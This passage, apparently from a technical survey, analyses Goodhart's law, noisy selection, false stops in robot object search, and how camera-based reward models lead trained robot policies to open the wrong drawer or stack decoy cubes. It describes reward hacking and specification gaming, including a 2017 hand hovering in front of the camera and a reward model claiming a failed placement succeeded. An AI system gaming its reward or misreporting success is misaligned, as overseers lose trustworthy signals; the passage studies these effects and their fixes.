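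Stricter selection can start to do harm before it reaches the extreme limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error, whose density falls as a fixed power of its size. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the selected rocks first rises and then drops back to where it began. Among the top readings, value and reading can even become negatively correlated, because power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. A poor rock needs a larger error to be selected, so the poor rocks that pass tend to pass by a wider margin.

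The comparison also favours the searcher if value has a heavier tail than error. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model of that case, the correlation between reading and value approaches 1 among the top readings. Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that his team modelled lease bids with the lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. That alone doesn't make high estimates of oil unreliable, because the sizes of oil fields may have heavy tails too.

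All these results assume that error and value are independent. If they are not, even light-tailed errors can spoil the search. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the sensor is noisy only on rocks of ordinary value and exact on all others. Because exceptional rocks are rare, almost every extreme reading comes from an ordinary rock with a large error, and the average value stops rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors mostly occur where value is low. Choosing the highest readings then drives the expected value to its minimum. In that construction, the value falls faster when the error tail is lighter, so the shape of the tail is not enough to predict the damage.

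### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The thousand-rock case is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The simple model of this effect uses normal noise. The same mechanism applies when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but the results are much worse.

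Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. This failure can occur without random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which the true outcome rises with the dose of a treatment, then falls to zero at the maximum dose. An analyst who fits a straight line across the whole range of doses finds an upward slope and picks the maximum dose because the line predicts a good outcome there. Checking the choice on held-out data with the same straight line would not reveal the mistake.

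Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without improving the goal. Tampering is the clearest example. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims, such as a landowner who scatters metal over worthless ground before the rover arrives.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. Both views hold for the thousand rocks. The posterior mean removes the false expectation of 4.6, but the rover still brings home 2.3 from a field whose richest rock averages 3.2. Only a better sensor or more measurement can recover the difference.

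### Is it gaming?

There is a good case for calling this a statistical effect rather than gaming. The rover's choices have no effect on the errors, and a geologist with the same readings would pick the same rock. Picking the highest of 1,000 readings also beats picking a rock at random on both the true value and the proxy, so it is not reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition with random choice as the base policy. Even in the limit of heavy-tailed independent errors, the rover does no worse than random choice.

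The case weakens when the agent can influence how much error its readings contain. Suppose the rover's reward is the highest reading of the day, and its measuring time is fixed. It can count X-rays briefly at 1,000 rocks, or count four times as long at 250 rocks, which halves the typical error. Brief counting gives a best reading of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3, as before. Careful counting gives a best reading of about 3.2 and a true value of about 2.5. Brief counting therefore earns more reward but finds less ore, so the reward is hackable in Skalse's sense. A rover trained on this reward would learn to prefer noisy measurements without tampering with the detector.

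An agent can also select for errors in its own estimates as it learns. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, estimates the future reward of each action and updates its estimates using the highest one available in the next state. If those estimates contain random errors, the maximum is too high on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) cites a result that, with m actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the overestimate can reach γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where γ is the weight on future reward. With ten actions, that is about 0.82γε. The usual remedy, double Q-learning, selects the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, which is like measuring the chosen rock again. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes a common version of this remedy for large neural networks as only partial.

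An agent that overestimates an action's value will repeat that action. Each repeat gives a new reading, and if the errors are independent, they average out and the agent stops favoring the action. In a small test problem in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020), a Q-learning agent was very likely to prefer the wrong first move after a few episodes, but this became less likely with more episodes.

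If the error at a rock repeats, however, the rover receives the same false reward on every visit. A rover that learns from that reward will keep going back, and further training will only strengthen this behavior.

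## Object search: stopping at a false match, and looking again

In object-goal navigation, a household robot has to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar building, usually within 500 steps. It also tends to repeat recognition errors, since a sofa that looks like a bed from the doorway will probably still look like one a second later. If the robot stops at the wrong object, it can't correct the mistake, because stopping ends the search.

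### From search to stop

Most current systems divide the work among several programs. One builds a map from depth images and chooses where to explore next, often a frontier, which is a boundary between floor the robot has seen and space it has not. VLFM, which several experiments below build on, ranks frontiers by how well the view towards each one matches the target's name. Meanwhile, an object detector examines the camera images, draws a box around anything that resembles the target and gives it a confidence score. In the simplest systems, if the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the robot goes to the object and stops.

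Mirghasemi and Taheri add a validation step. Their robot treats a detection as a candidate, drives to a spot with a better view, and has a separate validator compare the object with the full request. If the validator rejects the object, the robot records the rejection and keeps searching. In three simulators, the validator classified 84 to 90 percent of candidates correctly. The robot completed 84 percent of its searches in one simulator but only 40 and 44 percent in the others, and some of those searches failed before the validator had a candidate to check.

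In other systems, recognition is the main difficulty. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) sorts 600 searches by what the robot detected. The robot detected a wrong target in 115 of them, and in 72 of those it stopped in the wrong place. It detected no target at all in only 30 searches.

### Confidence, presence and base rates

A detector's confidence reflects how closely part of an image resembles the detector's examples of a bed. A sofa in full view can resemble them more than a distant, half-hidden bed does. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLOSER* that look-alikes often receive high confidence, so raising the threshold removes true targets before it removes these errors. If the sofa scores 0.8 and the bed 0.6, for example, a threshold of 0.7 rejects the bed and keeps the sofa.

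*PSG-Nav* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the confusion to using detectors trained on real images in simulators that show rendered scans. It also describes such detectors' confidence scores as too poorly calibrated to add up over time, so its system counts each detection as one vote for a label instead.

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if targets are rare. Suppose a robot collects 1,000 candidate views, of which 5 show the target. Its detector recognises the target in 90 percent of the views that contain it and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the rest. On average that gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 correct alarms and 0.02 × 995 = 19.9 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

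4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 18%.

If a second check is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, it passes 4.05 of the correct alarms and 0.4 of the false ones, and the share of alarms that are correct rises to about 91 percent. But the two checks together recognise the target in only 81 percent of the views that show it. If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes all 24.4 alarms and the share stays at 18 percent.

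Most real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If a tenth of the false alarms come from look-alikes that always pass both checks, and the errors are otherwise independent, the share is about 63 percent. If half of them do, the share is about 29 percent, so a few such look-alikes can remove most of the benefit of looking twice.

### CLOSER: yes, no and uncertain

CLOSER replaces the stopping rule of an existing search system. It takes control when a detector finds a candidate, and returns control if it rejects the candidate. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, uses the view to assign probabilities to the answers yes, no and uncertain.

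Wu and colleagues labelled a training view "uncertain" if the candidate covered less than 2 percent of the image, filled less than 40 percent of its box (a sign that something hides part of it), or was more than three metres away on average. This label applied whether or not the candidate was the target. They labelled the remaining views yes or no using the simulator's annotations. The model therefore learned to recognise views that the robot can improve by moving.

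If the answer is uncertain, a second network steers the robot towards the candidate, using only the candidate's outline and the depth image. This network learned by imitating paths that keep well clear of walls, because walls might block the view. Along the way, CLOSER stores up to four views, and a small network combines their probabilities. The robot acts as soon as the combined answer becomes yes or no. If the answer is still uncertain when the robot is within a metre of the candidate, CLOSER picks the more likely one.

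CLOSER stores a new view only if it differs enough from those already stored, and a test of this rule gives direct evidence about errors shared between views. On held-out candidates, CLOSER wrongly accepted 11.4 percent of non-targets when it used only the latest image, 9.2 percent when it used the latest four, and 7.5 percent when it used four dissimilar images.

Wu and colleagues added CLOSER to eight search systems and tested each on three sets of scanned buildings. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations, by 3.6 percentage points on average and 4.9 at most. SPL, which gives less credit for roundabout routes, rose by 2.0 points on average. ApexNav, which already combined several views of a candidate, gained the least. CLOSER also includes its own detector, so part of the improvement may come from better detections.

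A closer analysis of VLFM shows what happened to the gains. It assigned each failed search in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings, to a single cause. In a false stop, the robot stops at something that isn't a target, and in a false rejection, it detects a true target but then rejects or abandons it. All figures are percentages of searches.

| Stopping rule on VLFM | Success | False stops | False rejections | Other failures |
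|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 63.6 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Yes/no check by GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Yes/no check by a local model | 64.4 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| Three answers, no approach | 65.3 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 10.9 |
| Full CLOSER | 66.1 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 18.2 |

Allowing the answer "uncertain" without moving the robot closer reduced false stops but raised false rejections, because VLFM often moved away before getting a good view of a target it was undecided about. Moving the robot closer fixed much of that. Yet false stops and false rejections together fell by 17.5 points, while success rose by only 2.5. Many robots that no longer stopped at the wrong object instead ran out of steps, collided or ended with a candidate still undecided. Wu and colleagues attribute over 90 percent of VLFM's original failures to the stopping decision. That figure describes how the searches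 ended, but it greatly overstates how much a better stopping decision could improve success.

The same look-alikes also led to false stops most often under all three stopping rules. When the robot was looking for a bed and the detector proposed a sofa, the detector alone led to a false stop in 79.2 percent of cases, a yes/no check in 53.1 percent and CLOSER in 35.4 percent. Stools proposed as chairs came next, followed by sinks proposed as toilets. One would expect this shared ranking if the later checks share some of the detector's errors. A few objects, such as daybeds arranged as sofas, stayed ambiguous even at close range.

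Looking again takes little extra movement or processing time. Approaching candidates that were uncertain at first added 1.69 metres of travel on average, or about seven forward moves plus any turns. It led to a correct answer before the one-metre limit in 83.6 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for a robot that only looked around on the spot. Each stored view took 0.28 seconds to process. Continuing the search after a rejection uses more steps, which come out of the same allowance of 500.

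### Other checks before stopping

A second look can help even if it uses the same model. *ReMemNav* (Wu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) first gives a vision-language model six views of the robot's surroundings and asks it to choose a direction, describe the scene and report whether the target is visible. If the model reports the target, the system shows it that one view again and asks only whether the target is there. Removing this check cut the success rate from 56.2 to 45.9 percent, so the narrower image and simpler question apparently changed enough of the model's answers to help. Each check takes about 2.8 seconds, on top of an average decision time of 5.7 seconds.

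Another view is little help against an object that looks wrong from every angle. PSG-Nav therefore draws on past searches. It keeps one memory of correct finds and another of false matches, with at most ten entries in each, and every entry records an object's appearance, its neighbours and its room. For a new candidate the system computes

S_final = S_det + S_pos − 2·S_neg,

where S_det is the detector's score, S_pos is the similarity to the closest correct find and S_neg is the similarity to the closest false match. The robot stops only if the total exceeds 0.61. The check raised success from 63.5 to 66.1 percent, and a memory that Chen and colleagues filled beforehand and then froze did almost as well, at 66.0. But the system has to learn after each search whether the find was correct. A robot's owner could supply that information easily, whereas the ore company would have to assay the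 rock.

Systems also differ in how they combine several views of one object. In *ERA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot stops only if an earlier view from a different position supports the current one. The robot has no depth sensor and estimates distances from colour images. Nearby views share errors in these estimates, so the system relies on the latest reliable view as the robot approaches instead of averaging the estimates. Removing both the position updates and the stopping checks lowered success from 70.1 to 67.6 percent.

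Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation*, screen each detection on its own. A vision-language model sees the image cropped to the candidate's box, and its answer decides whether the detection enters the map that permits a stop. This gate rejected 16.7 percent of candidate detections. The system cannot remove a detection after accepting it, but a rejected object can come up again in a later image, which favours acceptance. If such a gate wrongly accepted a sofa in 10 percent of images, with independent errors, the sofa would have an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once in 20 images. Independent errors would help if the robot required agreement between images, but here one acceptance is enough. Lan and colleagues tested five variants of the system, each with one part changed, but none removed the gate, so its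 effect on success is unknown.

Huang and colleagues found that a similar one-way rule can ruin a map. VLFM keeps every obstacle it records. When they replaced its depth sensor with estimated depth, its success rate fell from 68.2 to 10.8 percent, although the estimates were off by only about 10 percent on average. Inconsistent estimates of the same walls accumulated until they blocked the doorways on the map, and the robot stopped because it had nowhere left to explore. The success rate recovered to 61.7 percent once later views could erase obstacles and the robot could return to mapped areas to look again.

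| System | What the check uses | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSER on VLFM | Up to four views, with an approach if uncertain | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| ReMemNav | One view again, same model | 45.9% | 56.2% |
| PSG-Nav | Memories of correct and false finds | 63.5% | 66.1% |
| ERA | Agreement between positions, updated distances | 67.6% | 70.1% |

Only the two figures within a row are comparable. VLFM alone scored 62.6, 63.6 and 68.2 percent on the same version of HM3D in three of these papers, and that spread is wider than most of the gains.

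### Correct finds that count as failures

The benchmark can also be wrong. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI models steered a simulated robot using only a colour camera and basic movements. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 63 of 300 object searches, where success meant stopping within a metre of a viewpoint that the benchmark lists for the target. A review of the recorded images found the target in view in 39 of those failures. Of the rest, only five were stops at a wrong object, while 16 were unfinished searches, two had unreachable goals, and one involved a disputed category.

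In one case the robot stopped in front of a television that nobody had annotated, and the nearest annotated television was 11.3 metres away. In another it stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in plain view, but the listed viewpoints were all on other sides. A volunteer who steered the robot through 100 searches in MP3D, another set of scanned buildings, lost points in the same way, scoring 71 percent under the strict rule and 85 percent with credit for visible targets. The volunteer rated their own success at over 95 percent.

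The count of 39 may be inaccurate because the reviewer was also Claude Opus 5.5, in a separate run, and no person independently checked its judgments. If the model mistakes the same sofas for beds when reviewing as when steering, it will count some wrong stops as correct finds. Zhou and colleagues also note that a visible target does not prove the approach succeeded.

Missing annotations can affect the checks themselves. CLOSER's training labels come from the simulator's annotations, so a clear view of an unlabelled television would train it to answer no. PSG-Nav would store the same television as a false match and use it as evidence against the next one.

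### Error or gaming?

Most of these failures are errors rather than specification gaming. A robot that wrongly stops at a sofa scores zero on the benchmark, and one that rejects a real bed also loses by its own score. VLFM comes a little closer to gaming because it steers towards views that match the target's name, which can draw it to look-alikes. But it follows a fixed rule and hasn't learned to seek out look-alikes.

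A robot that can choose its viewpoint could game its reward if it were rewarded for every match it reported. It might learn to find the angle from which a sofa looks most like a bed. This incentive arises when designers use a detector's output as a training reward. CLOSER's approach network doesn't have it, because the network learned by imitation and gets no reward for reporting a match. CLOSER correctly rejected 78.4 percent of the look-alikes that were uncertain at first.

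Incomplete annotations are a fault in the specification, but they make the robot lose points for doing what people wanted. They would lead to gaming only if developers trained a robot on the benchmark's score. Such a robot could score higher by driving past an unlabelled television to a labelled one eleven metres away, although its owner would have been happy with the first.

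## Camera-based reward models and the wrong object

A household robot that mistakes a sofa for a bed fails one search. If the robot's visual check also supplies the reward during training, the learning algorithm makes such mistakes more frequent, because a wrongly accepted attempt gets the same reward as a real success.

In an early example from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and their judgements supplied its reward. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Researchers have since handed much of the judging to reward models, which are networks trained to score behaviour and supply the reward. For a robot arm, a reward model usually takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a number for how well the robot did.

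### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a robot learns from a camera-based reward model. In the main task, a simulated arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. An attempt that falls short of this counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm also pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Most of the remaining failures achieve little. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so the experimenters have a hidden score, which measures the true objective and is never shown to the agent.

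The main reward model, Robometer, takes eight images from an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot has done the task by the last image. The second, RoboReward-8B, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) introduced in *RoboReward*, grades an attempt from 1 to 5.

Each training run started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and gave it 5,040 more attempts, with the reward model as the only source of reward. As a control, the team trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and number of attempts, but used a reward from the simulator, which measured how far the middle drawer was open at the end as a share of 54 millimetres. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

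| Reward in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The control's 1.6-point rise is within the margin of error. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95 percent interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Three further training runs with each reward showed the same pattern. Only the reward differed, so it must be the cause.

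A developer who watched the success rate would have seen only improvement, and the rate overstated that improvement. Across all eight Robometer training runs, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, while successes that also pulled it out rose by 5.1.

Whether this is specification gaming depends on how much the owner minds the policy opening the wrong drawer. If only successes count, the trained policy beats the one it started from, so this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition. Even then, Robometer is hackable in Skalse's sense, because the policies trained on it scored higher on Robometer than the control policies but succeeded 4.5 points less often. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad for the owner as opening the right one is good, the training left the owner no better off.

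Luo and colleagues then tested the policies on a physical arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one, running 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent under the starting policy to 24.2 percent after Robometer training, compared with 10.0 percent under the control reward. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a wide interval of 4.2 to 25.0 that excludes zero. Success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent under Robometer, but there were too few trials to establish a change that small. The team did no training on the robot, so the result shows that a behavior learned in simulation carries over to a real cabinet, but not that training on real images would produce it. Robometer did, however, give the starting policy's real wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 across all of that policy's real trials.

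### Why the reward model looked accurate

Developers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures before they use it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives .5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer reached .850 overall, but only .539, close to chance, between successes and wrong-object failures.

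The overall figure is an average, weighted by how many failures there are of each kind. The 512 attempts contained 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and Robometer separated successes from the others very well, at .914. So

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been .76. Something close to this happened with a second starting policy on another cabinet layout. Across all the attempts in that study, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was .372, worse than chance, while the overall figure was .813. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 had opened the wrong drawer. (Earlier training on both reward models had already shaped that policy, so it is a less clean test than the first.)

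To find out what Robometer was missing, the team rescored stored images under different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .747. Attempts that had opened the top drawer and failed at the original task averaged .602. Robometer's score evidently depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

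### How training multiplies each outcome

Training can make a policy choose the wrong drawer more often even if the reward model doesn't prefer that drawer. A simplified model of training shows why. In this model, the policy maximises its expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a particular attempt τ, let p(τ) be its probability after training, and let r(τ) be its score. Training then maximises

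Σ p(τ) r(τ) − β Σ p(τ) ln[p(τ)/p₀(τ)].

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The temperature β sets the price of moving away, so a low temperature means strong optimisation. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ, and at the maximum the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

r(τ) − β ln[p(τ)/p₀(τ)] − β − λ = 0.

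Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = p₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β} / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by the exponential of its reward, then rescales.

In a hypothetical example, a policy succeeds in 17 percent of attempts, handles the wrong object in 14 percent and fails in some other way in 69 percent. The reward model always scores these outcomes .8, .75 and .2, and the temperature is .5. The multipliers are e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 and e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, so the products are .842, .627 and 1.029. Dividing by their sum, 2.50, gives new shares of about 34, 25 and 41 percent. Although the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, wrong-object failures nearly double while success doubles, and only the share of other, low-scoring failures falls.

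The next table extends the example to lower temperatures and adds a version with the top two scores swapped. Each cell gives the percentages of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.

| Temperature | Success .8, wrong object .75 | Success .75, wrong object .8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 / 14 / 69 | 17 / 14 / 69 |
| .5 | 34 / 25 / 41 | 31 / 28 / 41 |
| .1 | 66 / 33 / 1 | 42 / 57 / 1 |
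| .02 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 9 / 91 / 0 |

The two columns look alike at high temperatures because it matters only whether an outcome scores above the average of all attempts, here about .38. The order of the top two outcomes matters only once the other failures are nearly gone. In the right-hand column, success rises and then collapses, and a developer who stopped early could not have predicted the collapse from the success rate.

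Real scores vary within each outcome, so strong optimisation favours whichever outcome produces the highest scores. Luo and colleagues observed the collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. In one training run on Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. They tested 29 cases in this restricted form, including some with a second task or another reward model called LIV. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29, but in none of the six that combined LIV with the drawer task.

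The formula is less exact for the main experiments, because their algorithm limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance, and because training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues set β to match the rise in reward in the Robometer training runs and calculated that success should rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2. For a different reward, a classifier trained on the simulator's records of success, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 16. The formula seems to predict the direction of a large change well but its size poorly.

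### Predictions made before training

An explanation fitted to one drawer could be a coincidence, so Luo and colleagues used it to make predictions about a second task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore takes the place of stacking the target, so the decoy stack's score should be compared with the target stack's score rather than with the average score of all attempts.

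Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. With a nearly red decoy in that position, the team predicted more wrong-object stacks, and training raised them from 20 to 69 percent. When the cubes were swapped, the team predicted no increase, and training cut wrong-object stacks from 18 percent to none. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position, but training used a mix of nearly red decoys and blue ones. Robometer could more easily tell the blue ones from the target, and the pooled scores favoured the target's position. As predicted, wrong-object stacks again fell from 18 percent to none. The first two arrangements are the most persuasive part of the study because the same reward model, cubes and algorithm gave opposite results when the cubes changed places.

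A developer can make the same comparison before any training. They run the starting policy, sort its attempts by outcome, score them with the reward model, and check whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. This check predicted the result in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction in advance. It requires labels for 120 to 512 attempts, which a person can supply by watching videos, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

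But a failure that nobody anticipated will be lost in the category of other failures. The check also covers only what the starting policy does, so if the simulated hand of 2017 never hovered in front of the camera before training, there would have been no examples of that failure to label.

### Putting the other objects back

The explanation also suggests removing any score the robot earns by moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues put the unnamed objects back where they started, left the robot and the named objects as they were, and gave Robometer newly rendered images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have opened nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the average score of successes hardly changed.

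Policies trained on the re-rendered images did about as well as the control, with 14.1 points more success and 1.9 points more wrong-object failures, though the latter difference was within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

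Simpler repairs failed. Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the upper drawer made the ranking worse. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts nudge another drawer. Stopping training earlier only reduced the damage, since wrong-object failures had grown at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its start. (A later section takes up KL penalties as a safeguard.)

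Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore and move each object, so it can't be used when training takes place on a real robot. A task that requires the robot to move an unnamed obstacle would presumably need a different rule. Luo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with three training runs each, and their study covers only cases with an obvious rival object.

### Rewards that are wrong and rewards that are too weak

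A reward model can also fail by giving too little reward for real progress. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures by comparing a policy's perceived success, which is the reward model's estimate of progress, with its true success. The paper classes a failure as reward hacking when perceived success is high but true success is low, and as signal-limited when both are low, meaning that the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

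The reward model SOLE-R1 analyzes the video and writes out at each step what has changed and how far the task has advanced. With SOLE-R1 as their only reward, robots that began with random movements reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks. They did so on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model and on five with Gemini. The general-purpose models failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1 failed mainly through weak signals. SOLE-R1's developers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and attributed 42 percent of GPT-5's failures to detecting a success that had not happened, compared with 9 percent of SOLE-R1's. The largest group of SOLE-R1's failures, 34 percent, came from missing a brief event such as the first contact with an object.

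When SOLE-R1 was trained without written reasoning, more of the failures came from weak signals. Removing realistic failed attempts from its training data substantially increased reward hacking, because the model then gave credit when the gripper was merely near its target. This fits the drawer result, in which the harmful errors involved attempts that resembled success.

The classification does not cover a policy that improves on both measures but does more harm, as the drawer policies did. The physical-robot experiments used one training run per task. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

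### False positives and how to reduce them

Most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a reward model has few examples of failure to learn from. To create failures, Lee and colleagues paired videos of successes with instructions that the robot had not carried out, and cut other videos short. They wanted the mismatched instructions to make RoboReward attend to the wording. On Luo and colleagues' drawer, RoboReward-8B still gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

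RoboReward-8B can still be a useful reward. Lee and colleagues used it to train a physical arm on two tasks and tested each result in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The illustrated false positives come from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google trained further on robotics. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer shut and to one that ended with the toy monkey apparently still held above the towel. When prompted to describe the second video, it wrote that the gripper had placed the monkey on the towel.

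In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of .83 between a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts and the success of policies trained with that model. They conclude that accuracy measured in advance is a good guide to usefulness. Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with the correlation but limit what can be concluded from it. Lee and colleagues measured only success, and success also rose with RoboReward-8B on the three-drawer cabinet. Nobody reported what the robot did in the 20 percent of drawer trials that failed.

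In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut, using a vision-language model to judge success from video. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the model's instruction without changing the model itself. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program keeps a wording if it improves the judgements on a few demonstrations. In scoring these judgements, the program gives correct rejections a hundred times the weight of correct acceptances.

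On a can-moving task, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of true successes that the model recognised from 100 to 68.8 percent. That is a good trade-off early in training, when few attempts succeed. If five attempts in 100 succeed and the same rates apply, the model rewards all five successes and about 25 failures under the original instruction, but three or four successes and no failures under the new one. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 percent higher with the new instruction than with the original, and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

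The figure of zero is probably too optimistic, though. The program chose the wording from up to a thousand proposals based on its results on the same three demonstrations, so the winner's curse applies. The negative examples are also all unfinished parts of expert demonstrations. None shows an expert moving the wrong object, and Gumbsch and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten instructions would reject such a demonstration.

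### The wording of the instruction

Rewording an instruction can remove false positives, so an unlucky rewording can presumably add them. Some of Demo2Reward's best instructions were inaccurate, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looked red to the model beside the gripper. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured how much wording matters using 2,390 recorded robot attempts. They wrote about nine paraphrases of each instruction, 21,673 in all, discarding any that changed the meaning. In one case, a model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

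A model counted as contradicting itself if it scored the same attempt 1 or 2 under one paraphrase and 4 or 5 under another. When the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 60.7 percent of the attempts, GPT-5.1 on 30.0 percent and RoboReward-8B on 11.4 percent. Each video gave a model nine chances to contradict itself, so these figures exaggerate how unreliable a single wording is. A single such paraphrase reversed the verdict on the original instruction 26.4 percent of the time for Flash-Lite and 4.2 percent for RoboReward-8B. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. RoboReward had some advantage because the recordings came from the benchmark that Lee and colleagues had built alongside it.

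A reward model can give stable scores under paraphrase without understanding the instruction. A model that ignored which drawer the instruction names would easily pass a paraphrase test, and RoboReward-8B did well on this one even though its scores barely depended on the choice of drawer. A useful test would need both rewordings, which should leave the score unchanged, and a different object, which should lower it.

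Jeung and colleagues found that, among models of similar average accuracy, those with fewer contradictions were better at picking the best of several recorded attempts, but they did not train a policy on the scores. A training run normally uses one wording throughout, so the robot would learn from the scoring errors which that wording produces on every attempt, rather than from contradictory rewards for the same behaviour.

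## Rewards for surprise and the pull of random noise

A reward model gives a robot a score to learn from on every attempt, but an agent rewarded only for finding something as rare as PIXL's chromium grains may finish a long training run without earning any reward. Designers often add a second reward for reaching unfamiliar places. This reward requires no detector for the target, but it can keep an agent in front of anything random, because random noise never becomes familiar.

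### Paying an agent to explore

With a bonus for exploration, the agent's reward at step t is

r_t = e_t + i_t,

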